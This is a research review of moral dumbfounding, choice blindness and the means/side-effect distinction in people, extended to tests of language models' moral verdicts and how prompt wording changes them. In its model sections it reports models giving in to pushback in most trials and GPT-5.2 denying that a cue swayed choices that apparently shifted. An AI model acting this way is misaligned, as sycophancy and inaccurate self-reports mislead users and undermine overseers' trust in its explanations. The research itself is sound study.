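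People may also object to incest on grounds other than harm. If someone thinks that sex between siblings is wrong in itself, an interviewer does not rebut that view by pointing out that the consequences were good. "It's just wrong" may then be a statement of principle, even though the researchers counted it as a failure to give a reason. All justifications end somewhere, and a person who had to explain why cruelty is wrong might soon say something similar.

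Royzman and colleagues then looked for people with neither kind of reason and found 14. Only three of them condemned Julie and Mark, and only one did so in the stubborn and puzzled way that Haidt had described. The researchers estimated that the true rate of dumbfounding was about zero.

That conclusion is too strong for a result that rests on 14 people, one of whom was dumbfounded. Royzman and colleagues also left out the Heinz dilemma. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of notes for a course in moral psychology, objects that they therefore did not test the prediction by Haidt and his colleagues that there would be more dumbfounding over harmless taboos than over Heinz.

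A deeper problem is that agreeing with a reason on a researcher's list doesn't show that someone had that reason, since they may never have thought of it before. (Rest's test, which asks people to rank reasons that someone else wrote, has the same difficulty.) McHugh therefore examined whether people could state the principles that might lie behind their verdicts, and whether they applied those principles to other cases. They did neither reliably. This inconsistency is a problem for Royzman and colleagues. If someone condemns Julie and Mark because the act might cause harm, but doesn't object to other acts that might cause harm, the risk of harm can't be the whole explanation.

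McHugh also reported three studies, using interviews and computer tasks, that reliably produced dumbfounding. He took it as the clearest sign of dumbfounding when people admitted they had no reason, and suggested that those who say "it's just wrong" may be disguising the same failure. In later work with participants from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa, he and other colleagues found dumbfounding in all three groups, though the stories that produced it differed. A story about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley produced the most dumbfounding among the Indian and the Middle Eastern and North African participants. The man dies in that story, so doubts about whether anyone is harmed cannot explain why these participants found no reason.

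David Pizarro and Paul Bloom accepted in 2003 that moral intuitions are fast, but argued that earlier reasoning shapes them. Suppose a woman gave up meat ten years ago after thinking hard about farming, and now recoils from a plate of lamb. Her verdict is immediate, but her earlier reasoning helped cause it, even though she may struggle to reconstruct the argument. Pizarro and Bloom also pointed out that people deliberate when they face real moral dilemmas. *Are good reasoners more incest friendly?*, a study of American adults, fits their view. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking mostly limited their moral condemnation to intrinsically harmful acts, such as theft and fraud. Those who scored lower were more likely to also condemn harmless acts, including sex between adult siblings and wearing pyjamas to work. This correlation can't show that reflection changed anyone's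 verdict, but it would be odd if reflection made no difference.

Both sides should be able to agree that people who cite inbreeding, but still condemn the siblings after remembering the contraception, did not need that reason for their verdict. The dispute is about emotional damage, because a person may stop mentioning it to an interviewer but still believe in it. Dumbfounding therefore shows that some stated reasons are unnecessary for the verdict, but not that the person had no reasons, let alone that the verdict was bad.

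### Explanations that come easily and are wrong

People who are dumbfounded at least know that something is missing. In other experiments, people readily explained their choices and got the causes wrong.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described the best-known example in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). People compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. As *Aligning to Illusions* recounts, they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by describing differences in quality that did not exist, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

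Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour much as an onlooker would, by relying on a general theory about what would plausibly make someone act that way rather than by observing the causes. Such an explanation can be correct, if the obvious cause is also the real one. But people's confidence in the explanation comes from the theory's plausibility, so their confidence does not show whether the theory is true of a particular choice.

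Choice blindness is a more dramatic version of the same problem. In the original experiments, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive. The experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

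Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg applied this to morality in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with statements about general moral principles or current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight terrorism. The questionnaire was rigged so that when a participant turned the page, a patch of paper with some of the original statements peeled away and exposed others with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to have strongly supported it. The researchers then asked participants to explain some of their answers, including two of the reversed ones.

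Participants failed to notice most of the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one of the two. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Their explanations cannot have been the causes of their original answers, because they supported the opposite answers.

People noticed between a third and a half of the reversals here, more than with faces, perhaps because they care more about their moral views. Some may have noticed but kept quiet out of politeness, as Royzman and colleagues suspected of Haidt's participants. *Aligning to Illusions* has evidence of this from 50 people who compared pairs of chatbot replies. They objected to only 9 per cent of 200 swaps, although 40 per cent of the participants showed some awareness that something was wrong. When they did not object, their explanations were about as long as those they gave for their real choices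 and took about as long to write. One participant had picked a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected reply instead, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

These findings mean that fluency, detail and apparent sincerity are weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. They do not prove that people usually misreport their reasons for views they really hold.

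### Similar tests on language models

A few researchers have given language models the stories from the dumbfounding research. Bonnay and Enguehard (2024), in *The moral reasoning of LLMs*, asked GPT-4 to rate how wrong seven acts were, from 0 to 100, and to justify each rating. In one story, also from Haidt's earlier work, a man has sex with a dead chicken from the supermarket, then cooks and eats it. GPT-4 rated this 95. Its justification acknowledged that no other person was harmed but cited disrespect for the animal, social taboos and the risk of food poisoning. The researchers then objected that the act, though gross, hurt nobody. GPT-4's reply agreed and lowered the rating to 89, but repeated the other reasons and added that most people would condemn the act.

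This is quite unlike a person who stammers that it's just wrong. But Bonnay and Enguehard supplied a prepared counter-argument for each story, whereas Haidt's interviewer could keep pressing, so a longer exchange might have gone differently. They saw it as a good sign that GPT-4's ratings always moved in the direction of the argument. They also asked GPT-4 to predict its ratings from its own justifications, and the predictions correlated strongly with the real ratings. This correlation is less impressive because the same model wrote the justifications and made the predictions, and its second justification of the chicken rating mentions that it is keeping "a very high score".

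*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on harmless taboo acts. The models judged these acts much as people do, though a little more leniently. Their ratings of how bothersome an act was predicted their ratings of its wrongness, but their ratings of its harm did not. Haidt had taken the same pattern in people as a sign of intuition. A model could learn this pattern from human writing without having any feelings, so the pattern alone cannot show how a model reached its verdict. GPT-5 also often agreed to help with acts it had just condemned.

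Choice blindness is harder to test on models, because a model usually has its earlier answer in front of it. *Aligning to Illusions* calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine corrected the mistake almost every time, and the other six accepted it in between 4 and 33 per cent of trials. When the models' first answers contained a choice but no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, although six models still caught nearly every error. Some models seem to have been checking the claim against the reasons they had already written. The experiment tests whether a model can consult a transcript, and it reveals little about whether the reasons in the transcript were accurate. It also used preferences between chatbot replies, and nobody appears to have published a version that reverses a model's moral verdicts.

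The same experiment points to a serious obstacle in interviewing models as Haidt interviewed people. In a separate condition, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but said the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 per cent. A model that drops its verdict when an interviewer objects may therefore be responding to the reasoning in the objection or merely to being contradicted.

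The closest parallel to the stockings comes from *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026). The researchers gave models moral choices, some with an added cue meant to sway them, and then asked whether anything was meant to influence the decision and whether it had worked. Sometimes the cue backfired and choices shifted significantly the other way. In 78 per cent of these backfires, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. One answer attributed the choice to saving seven lives rather than six, "independent of age". Most of these denials came from GPT-5.2. If the cue caused the shift, the denials can't all be true, but any one of them might be, since the shift appears only across many trials and the model would have made some of the same choices without the cue. Similarly, some of Nisbett and Wilson's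 participants would have picked the same pair of stockings wherever it lay.

People's failure to find a reason is informative because they can usually find one, as they did for Heinz. Language models hardly ever fail to give one. Kasat and colleagues obtained high-minded reasons from all 13 of their models. If a model would write a good justification whether or not the reasons in it had affected its verdict, the justification is almost no evidence that they did.

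Researchers can still use the other half of Haidt's method, which is to remove a reason and see whether the verdict changes. With a model, changing the story is safer than arguing, as in the nurse example. To test GPT-4's point about food poisoning, a researcher could start a new conversation in which the man cooks the chicken so thoroughly that nobody could fall ill.

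## Matched cases that separate people's reasons from their judgments

Haidt's interviewers argued against the reasons people gave for a verdict without knowing what the verdict depended on, so they could not tell a false reason from a true one that someone defended badly. In the early 2000s, the Harvard psychologist Marc Hauser and his colleagues first used matched cases, like the two stories about the nurse, to find an operative principle. They then asked people to explain why their verdicts differed, and checked whether each explanation could account for the difference.

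This check doesn't require a theory of ethics. An explanation fails if it cites only features that both stories share, such as confidentiality in the nurse example.

### The doctrine of double effect

Much of this research concerns the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from war. The doctrine forbids bombing civilians to win a war, even if ending the war would save more lives, but it may permit bombing a weapons factory when civilians nearby will die. The doctrine goes back to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, and the philosopher Philippa Foot brought it into modern moral philosophy in 1967.

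*The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) quotes a fuller version that also requires that the good outweighs the harm and that no morally better option exists. The experiments are designed to keep these conditions constant and vary only whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

The doctrine suits this kind of test because few people have studied it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) surveyed academics outside philosophy for *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, and only 9 per cent said they were familiar with both the doctrine and the trolley problem. If ordinary people's verdicts follow the doctrine anyway, researchers can ask whether those people can state it.

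### Denise, Frank, Ned and Oscar

Hauser and colleagues asked about 5,000 visitors to a website called the Moral Sense Test to judge three dilemmas and one control case with an obvious answer. They excluded the 2.7 per cent who got the control case wrong, for example by approving of a death that someone could have prevented without sacrificing anything.

In one dilemma, Denise is a passenger on a runaway train that is about to kill five people. She can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another, Frank is on a footbridge and can save the five only by shoving a large man into the train's path. Most people (89 per cent) judged Denise's action permissible, but only 11 per cent said the same of Frank's. The same gap appeared in all 36 groups large enough to test, defined by traits such as nationality, religion, age and education.

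However, the Denise and Frank cases are not well matched. Frank uses the man's death as a means, whereas the death Denise causes is a side effect. Frank also touches his victim and exposes him to a new threat, while Denise redirects an existing one. Any of these differences could have produced the gap.

Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote a more closely matched pair of cases. Ned can throw a switch that sends the train onto a side track, where a heavy man will slow it down and give the five people time to escape. Oscar can throw the same kind of switch, but on his side track a heavy object will slow the train, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. One man dies in each case, but Ned's plan works only because the man is there, while Oscar's would work just as well without him. Fifty-six per cent of people said Ned's action was permissible, and 72 per cent said Oscar's was.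 These figures come only from the first dilemma each person saw, so no earlier answer could have influenced them.

The researchers examined the explanations of 597 people who had permitted Denise's action and condemned Frank's. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it correctly identified any factual difference between the stories and claimed that it mattered. They set aside 267 explanations that were blank or added assumptions to the story. Of the remaining 330, only 30 per cent were sufficient. Some people attributed their judgments to a gut feeling. Others argued that Denise should save as many lives as possible but that Frank must not kill, without explaining why the same principle did not apply to both. Among people who had read some moral philosophy, 41 per cent gave a sufficient explanation, compared with 27 per cent of the rest.

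Explanations were harder to collect for Ned and Oscar, because only 5.8 per cent of people judged the two differently when they saw both in one session. Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote to people who had seen only one of the stories, on average about 20 weeks earlier, and asked them to judge the other. Of the 207 who replied, 68 judged Oscar's action permissible but not Ned's. The researchers discarded 45 of these respondents' explanations, mostly for adding assumptions, and found three of the remaining 23 sufficient.

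The sample is tiny, and the discarded explanations are a problem. The researchers set aside explanations that assumed, for example, that a man's body can't stop a train. Someone who believed this would have a good reason to condemn Ned, whose plan depends on the man's body, and to permit Oscar's action, which doesn't. Royzman and colleagues made a similar complaint about Haidt's interviews, in which participants doubted that the siblings' relationship would survive. Hauser and colleagues suspected that people added such assumptions because they couldn't otherwise explain their verdicts. That may often be true, but discarding the explanations doesn't settle whether it is.

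### Three principles compared

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, improved on this design by testing three principles with the same people. They used 18 pairs of stories, six for each principle. One story, about a man called Evan, shows how the pairs worked. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway boxcar, which stops it from killing five people. The researchers compared him with three others:

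- Jeff doesn't pull a lever that would stop the man from falling. Comparing him with Evan tests whether people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions.
- Frank pushes the man with his hands. This comparison tests whether physical contact matters.
- Dennis pulls a lever to divert the boxcar onto a side track, and the lever also drops a man onto that track. This comparison tests whether harm as a means seems worse than harm as a side effect.

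The 332 participants rated each person's conduct from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Average ratings differed in the expected direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. Participants then saw, side by side, up to five pairs in which their own ratings had fitted the principle. They were reminded which story they had rated more permissible and asked to explain why. The researchers removed 65 answers from people who had misunderstood something or written nonsense, leaving 526 explanations.

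Two coders sorted these into five categories, which could overlap. The last column of the table shows how well they agreed.

| What the explanation did | Action or omission | Contact or no contact | Means or side effect | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named a difference that could account for the verdicts | 81% | 60% | 32% | 0.77 |
| Named a principle that could not account for them | 6% | 10% | 16% | 0.32 |
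| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 4% | 22% | 0.78 |
| Denied that there was any moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% | 0.67 |
| Added facts or blamed a slip, such as a wrong click | 10% | 32% | 29% | 0.69 |

Kappa is the coders' actual agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. The coders agreed on 89 per cent of explanations, both on whether a reason was sufficient and on whether it failed to fit. But failures were rare, so two coders who nearly always answered "no" would agree about 84 per cent of the time by chance, and (0.89 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) is only about 0.3. This is well below 0.6, the level at which Cushman and colleagues consider agreement fair. The study therefore doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how common failures are, even though they are the clearest examples of people giving a false explanation.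 The figures for sufficient reasons are more reliable, although Cushman was one of the coders.

People gave sufficient reasons almost twice as often for contact as for the means/side-effect distinction, although the two moved ratings by nearly the same amount when averaged over six pairs (0.47 and 0.46 points). The trouble people had explaining the means/side-effect pairs therefore does not seem to come from a weak effect on their verdicts, as it would if, for example, they had rated Dennis one point above Evan through inattention and had nothing to explain. Cushman and colleagues also adjusted for the size of the difference in each pair, and the three principles still differed.

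Cushman and colleagues also tested whether the added facts and claimed slips were all honest reports of ordinary mistakes. If so, they should have been equally common whichever principle a pair tested. They followed 9 per cent of the judgments about contact pairs and means/side-effect pairs, but 5 per cent of those about action/omission pairs. Cushman and colleagues concluded that people made some of them up when they had no better explanation, though on these figures more than half could still be true.

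People's access to their own moral principles therefore varies from one principle to another. Kohlberg assumed that the principles people state are the ones they use, and for the means/side-effect pairs that was usually not so. But if people always invented their reasons without regard to what had moved them, it would be strange for them to name a suitable difference in 81 per cent of their explanations of the action/omission pairs. (In 95 per cent of the sufficient explanations for all the pairs, this was the very difference the researchers had varied.)

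Cushman and colleagues also noted that Haidt had asked a harder question than theirs. His participants had to say why sex between siblings is wrong, but perhaps the principle behind their verdict was that siblings should not have sex, which they could easily state. Someone who explains that Evan acted and Jeff did not might be just as unable to explain why harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions. People who are dumbfounded can't defend their principle any further, but they may still know which principle they are following.

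### Stating a principle and using it

The participants who explained their verdicts on Evan and Jeff had both stories in front of them, and the stories were almost identical. They could have found the relevant difference by comparing the two, whatever had led them to their verdicts. Cushman and colleagues acknowledged this, and said their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning from a principle than at confirming it. People who can't state a principle even with both stories in view probably didn't reason from it, but those who can state it may have worked it out only when the researchers asked.

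A brain-imaging study suggests that people can judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful actions without deliberately applying a rule. *Judgment before principle* (Cushman, Murray and colleagues, 2011) reports scans of people making both kinds of judgment. *The Philosopher in the Theater* (Cushman and Greene) explains the reasoning behind the experiment. Suppose people excuse a doctor who lets a patient die by applying a rule that letting die is not killing. Then those who draw the sharpest line between actions and omissions should show the most activity, when they judge omissions, in a brain region associated with deliberately applying abstract rules. Instead, activity there was highest in people who condemned omissions almost as strongly as actions. It seems that treating omissions more leniently took no special effort, and that people had to think to override this tendency.

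Activity in a brain region is only indirect evidence of what someone is thinking, and this result is a correlation. But it fits with experiments on where these distinctions come from. Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, rewrote the pairs so that nothing moral was at stake. In one pair, a cord hanging from Ed's car knocks a rock off a cliff as he drives, while Jack could slow down so that his cord stops a rock from falling, but keeps driving. The 20 people who read the harmless versions thought both kinds of conduct equally permissible, but rated actions such as Ed's as more of a cause of what happened than omissions such as Jack's. They also rated outcomes brought about as a means as more intended than side effects. Physical contact had no clear effect on either rating.

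Cushman and Young inferred that people judge omissions less harshly mainly because omissions seem less causal, and side effects less harshly because they seem less intended. If so, someone who says "Evan did something and Jeff didn't" has correctly named the difference that would change their verdict, but has left out that Jeff seemed less of a cause of the harm. The explanation is enough to predict their verdicts in similar cases, but it describes only part of their thinking.

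Verdicts may sometimes shape the principles people profess. In their 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees to judge two trolley cases. Everyone judged a case in which someone diverts a boxcar with a switch. Half also judged a case in which someone pushes a man to his death to save five people, and the other half judged one in which someone drops him through a trapdoor. Participants later said whether it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. Among those without philosophy degrees, 60 per cent of those who had read about pushing said killing as a means was worse, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read about the trapdoor.

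The doctrine of double effect treats the push and the trapdoor alike, because the man's death is a means in both. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that people reacted more strongly to the push because of the contact, then endorsed the doctrine as a convenient explanation for that reaction. The philosophers' answers differed in the same direction (63 against 57 per cent), but the difference could be due to chance.

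*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, found that the order in which philosophers read the cases affected how many endorsed the doctrine. When the switch came first, 62 per cent endorsed it, compared with 46 per cent when the switch came second. The effect did not appear in 2015, when the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, but that study differed in several ways and too few of its participants repeated the original conditions for a direct comparison. The order of the cases did still affect verdicts. Participants gave pushing and switching the same rating 24 per cent of the time when they read about the switch first and 45 per cent when they read about it second, and philosophers were no less susceptible to this effect than other participants.

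### Factors that people notice but reject

Most explanations of the pairs that differed in physical contact were sufficient, but many people were unwilling to defend the principle they had followed. One participant admitted to having been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing" and could no longer justify that view. Greene imagines a friend calling from the trolley tracks for moral advice. Nobody would reply that it depends on whether the friend has to push the man or can use a switch.

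Yet pushing does affect people's verdicts in many parts of the world. Bago and colleagues repeated experiments from *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) with 27,502 people in 45 countries. In the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries, people found a sacrifice less acceptable when it required personal force. The researchers excluded 80.6 per cent of participants from the main analysis, many because they already knew such dilemmas, but the result was the same with those people included. They found strong evidence in Western countries that personal force matters more when the death is a means than when it is a side effect, but the evidence elsewhere was inconclusive.

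Someone who says "I condemned Frank because he used his hands" may be right about what caused their judgment, and the explanation may predict their other verdicts well, but they may still think it a bad reason. This complicates any study that asks people to justify their judgments, because they are being asked for good reasons. People who know that the pushing swayed them, but think it shouldn't have, may leave it out or look for a more respectable reason. The 60 per cent figure for contact could therefore understate how many people knew what had influenced them.

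Many philosophers have defended the means/side-effect distinction at length, but most people whose verdicts follow it can't name it. Its defenders often point out that it matches common intuitions about particular cases. Greene thinks people should be more suspicious of it once they understand its psychological origins. Neither argument depends on whether ordinary people mention the distinction when they explain their verdicts.

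### From group patterns to individual people

In one group, 72 per cent permit Oscar's action, and in another, 56 per cent permit Ned's, a gap of 16 percentage points. If the groups are otherwise alike, at least 16 people in 100 would judge the two stories differently when reading each without having read the other. The other 84 might judge both the same way, in which case the doctrine of double effect would not affect their verdicts. So a group result can show that a principle influences some people, but not which ones.

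The gap may also be smaller than Hauser and colleagues found. Feltz and May report two later studies that used the same kind of story and found no difference. In one study, 89 per cent permitted both actions, and in the other, 77 per cent did. When they combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants, the means/side-effect distinction affected verdicts, but most of the effect depended on physical contact. In studies where the same people rated both kinds of case on a scale, the average difference was 0.71 standard deviations when harming someone as a means also involved contact, and 0.24 when it did not. Feltz and May think the smaller effect is real and that some studies had too few participants to detect it.

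Ratings of Evan and Dennis differed by an average of half a point on the seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.68, so many participants must have rated the two men equally or in the opposite order. Cushman and colleagues asked for explanations only from people whose ratings fit the principle. Some of those people might have answered differently the next day, and for them "I see no moral difference" could be an accurate report.

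The same uncertainty affects the 68 people who permitted Oscar's action and condemned Ned's. They usually gave their two answers about 20 weeks apart, so some may simply have changed their minds about such cases. Checking this would have required another group to judge the same story twice, 20 weeks apart, and Hauser and colleagues reported no such comparison. Asking each person both questions many times would settle the matter in principle, but people remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent, as the 5.8 per cent figure suggests. A language model can answer each of two matched cases a hundred times in separate conversations, without seeing its earlier answers.

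## How the form of the question changes a model's verdict

A researcher who asks a model for a verdict on a case must choose which answers to allow, whether the verdict or the reason comes first, and where the instructions go. These choices make up the elicitation protocol. Ideally, the protocol would not affect the verdict, but in several recent experiments it had a large effect, even when the only change was requiring the model to give its reasons first.

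### Four ways to ask about the same quarrel

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In one post, the narrator had tried to talk their girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. A model could label the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one as at fault, or give no verdict.

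The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5, all since superseded, under four protocols. In the standard protocol, they asked for a verdict and then a paragraph of explanation. In the second, they asked for the explanation first. In the third, they kept the standard order but moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that developers use to tell a model how to behave. In the fourth, they gave the models the post without instructions, then used another language model to sort the replies into the same categories of blame.

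The table shows how often each change to the standard protocol produced a different verdict on 100 unaltered posts. The noise floor is how often a model changes its verdict when asked the identical question again, measured here as the share of posts on which three repetitions did not all produce the same verdict.

| Model | Noise floor | Explanation first | Instructions moved | No set format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
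| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts, against a noise floor of 8.3 per cent. The real gap is probably narrower, because the noise floor comes from the full collection, where more than half of the verdicts were that the other party was at fault, and those verdicts are the most stable. For the protocol test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose posts so that four kinds of verdict were equally common, including the rarer and less stable ones. Chance alone would therefore have changed more than 8.3 per cent of verdicts in this sample, and the effects would be smaller in a typical batch of Reddit posts. For GPT-4.1, though, the differences are too large to be due to chance.

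Moving the instructions changed almost exactly as many verdicts as switching the order of verdict and explanation. Since moving the instructions added no reasoning, reasoning may not be what changed the verdicts when the order was switched. GPT-4.1 was nearly twice as sensitive to where the instructions appeared as to the order of verdict and explanation, while Claude's verdicts changed little in either case.

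The order of the verdict and the explanation mattered much more than the overall totals suggest. When the verdict came first, 71 per cent of verdicts put all the blame on one side, compared with 67.2 per cent when the explanation came first.

Removing the format changed 55 per cent of verdicts. The share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent, and 21 per cent of replies gave no verdict. The models tended to offer support and practical advice instead. The missing verdicts can't account for the whole fall in blame, because even if all of those replies had blamed the narrator alone, the share would have been only 30.2 per cent.

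This result is also the least certain, because someone has to decide which verdict a free reply gives. A reply that the worry about the tea is understandable but that the girlfriend can make her own choices could be read as gently blaming the narrator or as blaming nobody. Two people sorted 100 of the replies, deliberately chosen to over-represent difficult ones, and agreed on only 66.1 per cent (a kappa of 0.57). Some of the 55 per cent must therefore come from the sorting rather than from a change in the models' judgment of the narrator.

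The annotators agreed more often when they only had to say whether a reply put any blame on the narrator, matching on 88.7 per cent of replies (a kappa of 0.76). On this simpler question, the models still shifted mostly towards clearing the narrator. In a larger sample of 1,200 texts, most of them reworded posts, changes of protocol moved 1,715 verdicts from blaming the narrator to clearing the narrator, and 395 the other way.

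The wording of the post also affected the verdicts. Small edits, such as an added remark about the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of them, about as many as repeating the unedited post did. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3 per cent. When the researchers replaced the closing question in the tea case with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming the narrator.

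### Quick answers and reasoned answers

The standard and explanation-first protocols both ask for reasons, so comparing them shows only the effect of the order. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) also tested models without asking for reasons. They gave 12 open models two-choice questions from four collections of moral cases, using one prompt that asked only for the answer and another that asked for written reasoning first. Reasoning raised agreement with the collections' own answers by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and telling the models to reason from first principles raised it by 7.3. These are net gains, so reasoning changed at least that share of answers, and probably more, since it will have turned some right answers into wrong ones.

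*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compared prompts for quick, intuition-like answers with prompts for explicit reasoning, and the quick answers were closer to human intuitions. With reasoning, models tended to favour the best consequences or follow a rule, sometimes sacrificing autonomy and privacy. The choice of cases may explain the disagreement. This study used taboos, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI systems. Reasoning about harm leads away from what most people think when the case is a harmless taboo, such as Julie and Mark's.

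Newer models look much steadier at first. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five of them on 100 scenarios, first with "thinking mode" off and then with it on, so that the model wrote a chain of thought before answering. The same prompt, used in both modes, asked for a verdict followed by two or three sentences of reasoning. Each model answered every question three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. Thinking changed the verdict in 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5.

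Several features of the experiment would keep these numbers low. The models chose between two verdicts instead of five, and taking the majority of three answers removed some of the noise. Many of the scenarios were textbook cases that were almost certainly in the models' training data. Some models also produced very short chains of thought. Claude's averaged 33 tokens, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

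The changes were also concentrated in the scenarios on which the models disagreed. On the 79 scenarios where all five models agreed with thinking off, turning it on changed only four verdicts. The percentages above add up to about 25 changes, so about 21 came from the other 21 scenarios. That is roughly one verdict in five, about the same rate as in the Reddit experiment, where the researchers had deliberately included many fragile verdicts. Reasoning before answering seems to make little difference to easy cases and a good deal to contested ones.

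The five models also agreed slightly more on the disputed scenarios when they used thinking. On average, 6.7 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed, up from 5.4. But Madur had selected these scenarios because the models disagreed about them, so some of the disagreements were probably due to chance and would have disappeared in any second round, with or without thinking.

Madur also asked each model which ethical theory its answer rested on. Thinking changed this label in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios, more often than it changed the verdict. This is weak evidence that the stated basis of a judgment is less stable than the judgment, because the models had six theories to choose from but only two verdicts, and their labels varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios when Madur just repeated the question.

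Models that reason at length also change their verdicts when the protocol changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and found that 19.4 per cent of their verdicts changed. That figure comes from the sample of mostly reworded posts, so it can't be compared directly with the 22.8 per cent for ordinary models. QwQ-32B was the least stable, at 22.9 per cent, although it often reconsidered in its chains of thought.

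### Refusals that look like moral views

A protocol can also make a model that declined to answer appear to hold a moral view. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was more willing to sacrifice one person to save five than GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), Himmelreich repeated their experiment with GPT-4o and three other models, then varied the wording.

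The original prompt named the trolley problem and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o said yes 14 per cent of the time. When Himmelreich asked instead whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it said yes 99 per cent of the time. Under the original prompt, GPT-4o had said no in only 17 per cent of its answers, refused in 21 per cent and given no clear answer in 48 per cent, so the low rate of yes answers mostly did not reflect objections to the sacrifice. Counting only the yes answers would have greatly overstated the moral difference between the two kinds of model.

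Himmelreich suspects that "Should I" makes GPT-4o cautious because it sounds like a request for advice. That can't be the whole explanation, because describing the scenario in full raised the figure to 100 per cent even with "Should I" still in place.

In the footbridge case, GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the man, however Himmelreich worded the question. The reasoning models sometimes did, but how often depended heavily on the wording. o3-mini endorsed it 2 per cent of the time with the original prompt, 71 per cent with a full description and 53 per cent when the question was whether pushing him was permissible. For o3, the corresponding figures were 5, 43 and 9 per cent.

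Some of these changes are reasonable, because the questions differ in meaning. A person can think an action permissible without recommending it. GPT-4o-mini almost never advised pushing the man but called it permissible 92 per cent of the time, which could be a coherent position. It could also reflect a tendency to answer yes, since the same model kept answering yes to the lever question after Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". Wording also affects people's judgments. *Moral judgment reloaded* describes research in which participants judged the same transgressions more severely when the question used "wrong" than when it used "forbidden".

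Himmelreich also found by accident that GPT-4o's answers changed between sessions. Nine days after the first test, the same version of the model received the same prompt, and its rate of yes answers had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent, though its answers were stable within each session. Noise measured in one afternoon may therefore understate the variation between results collected weeks apart.

### People who expect to justify themselves

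Psychologists have also asked whether having to give reasons changes people's moral judgments. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, had 165 people judge 48 dilemmas. They told half the participants to think of reasons to justify their answers, and warned them that they would have to explain some of those answers later. They told the other half to trust their gut reactions.

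The two groups gave similar answers on dilemmas built like the trolley problem, where harming someone produces a better outcome overall. But the set also included dilemmas in which acting would prevent harm, and others in which acting would do more harm than good. With this wider range, the researchers could separately estimate how much people's answers depended on consequences and how much on moral norms, such as the rule against causing harm. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms.

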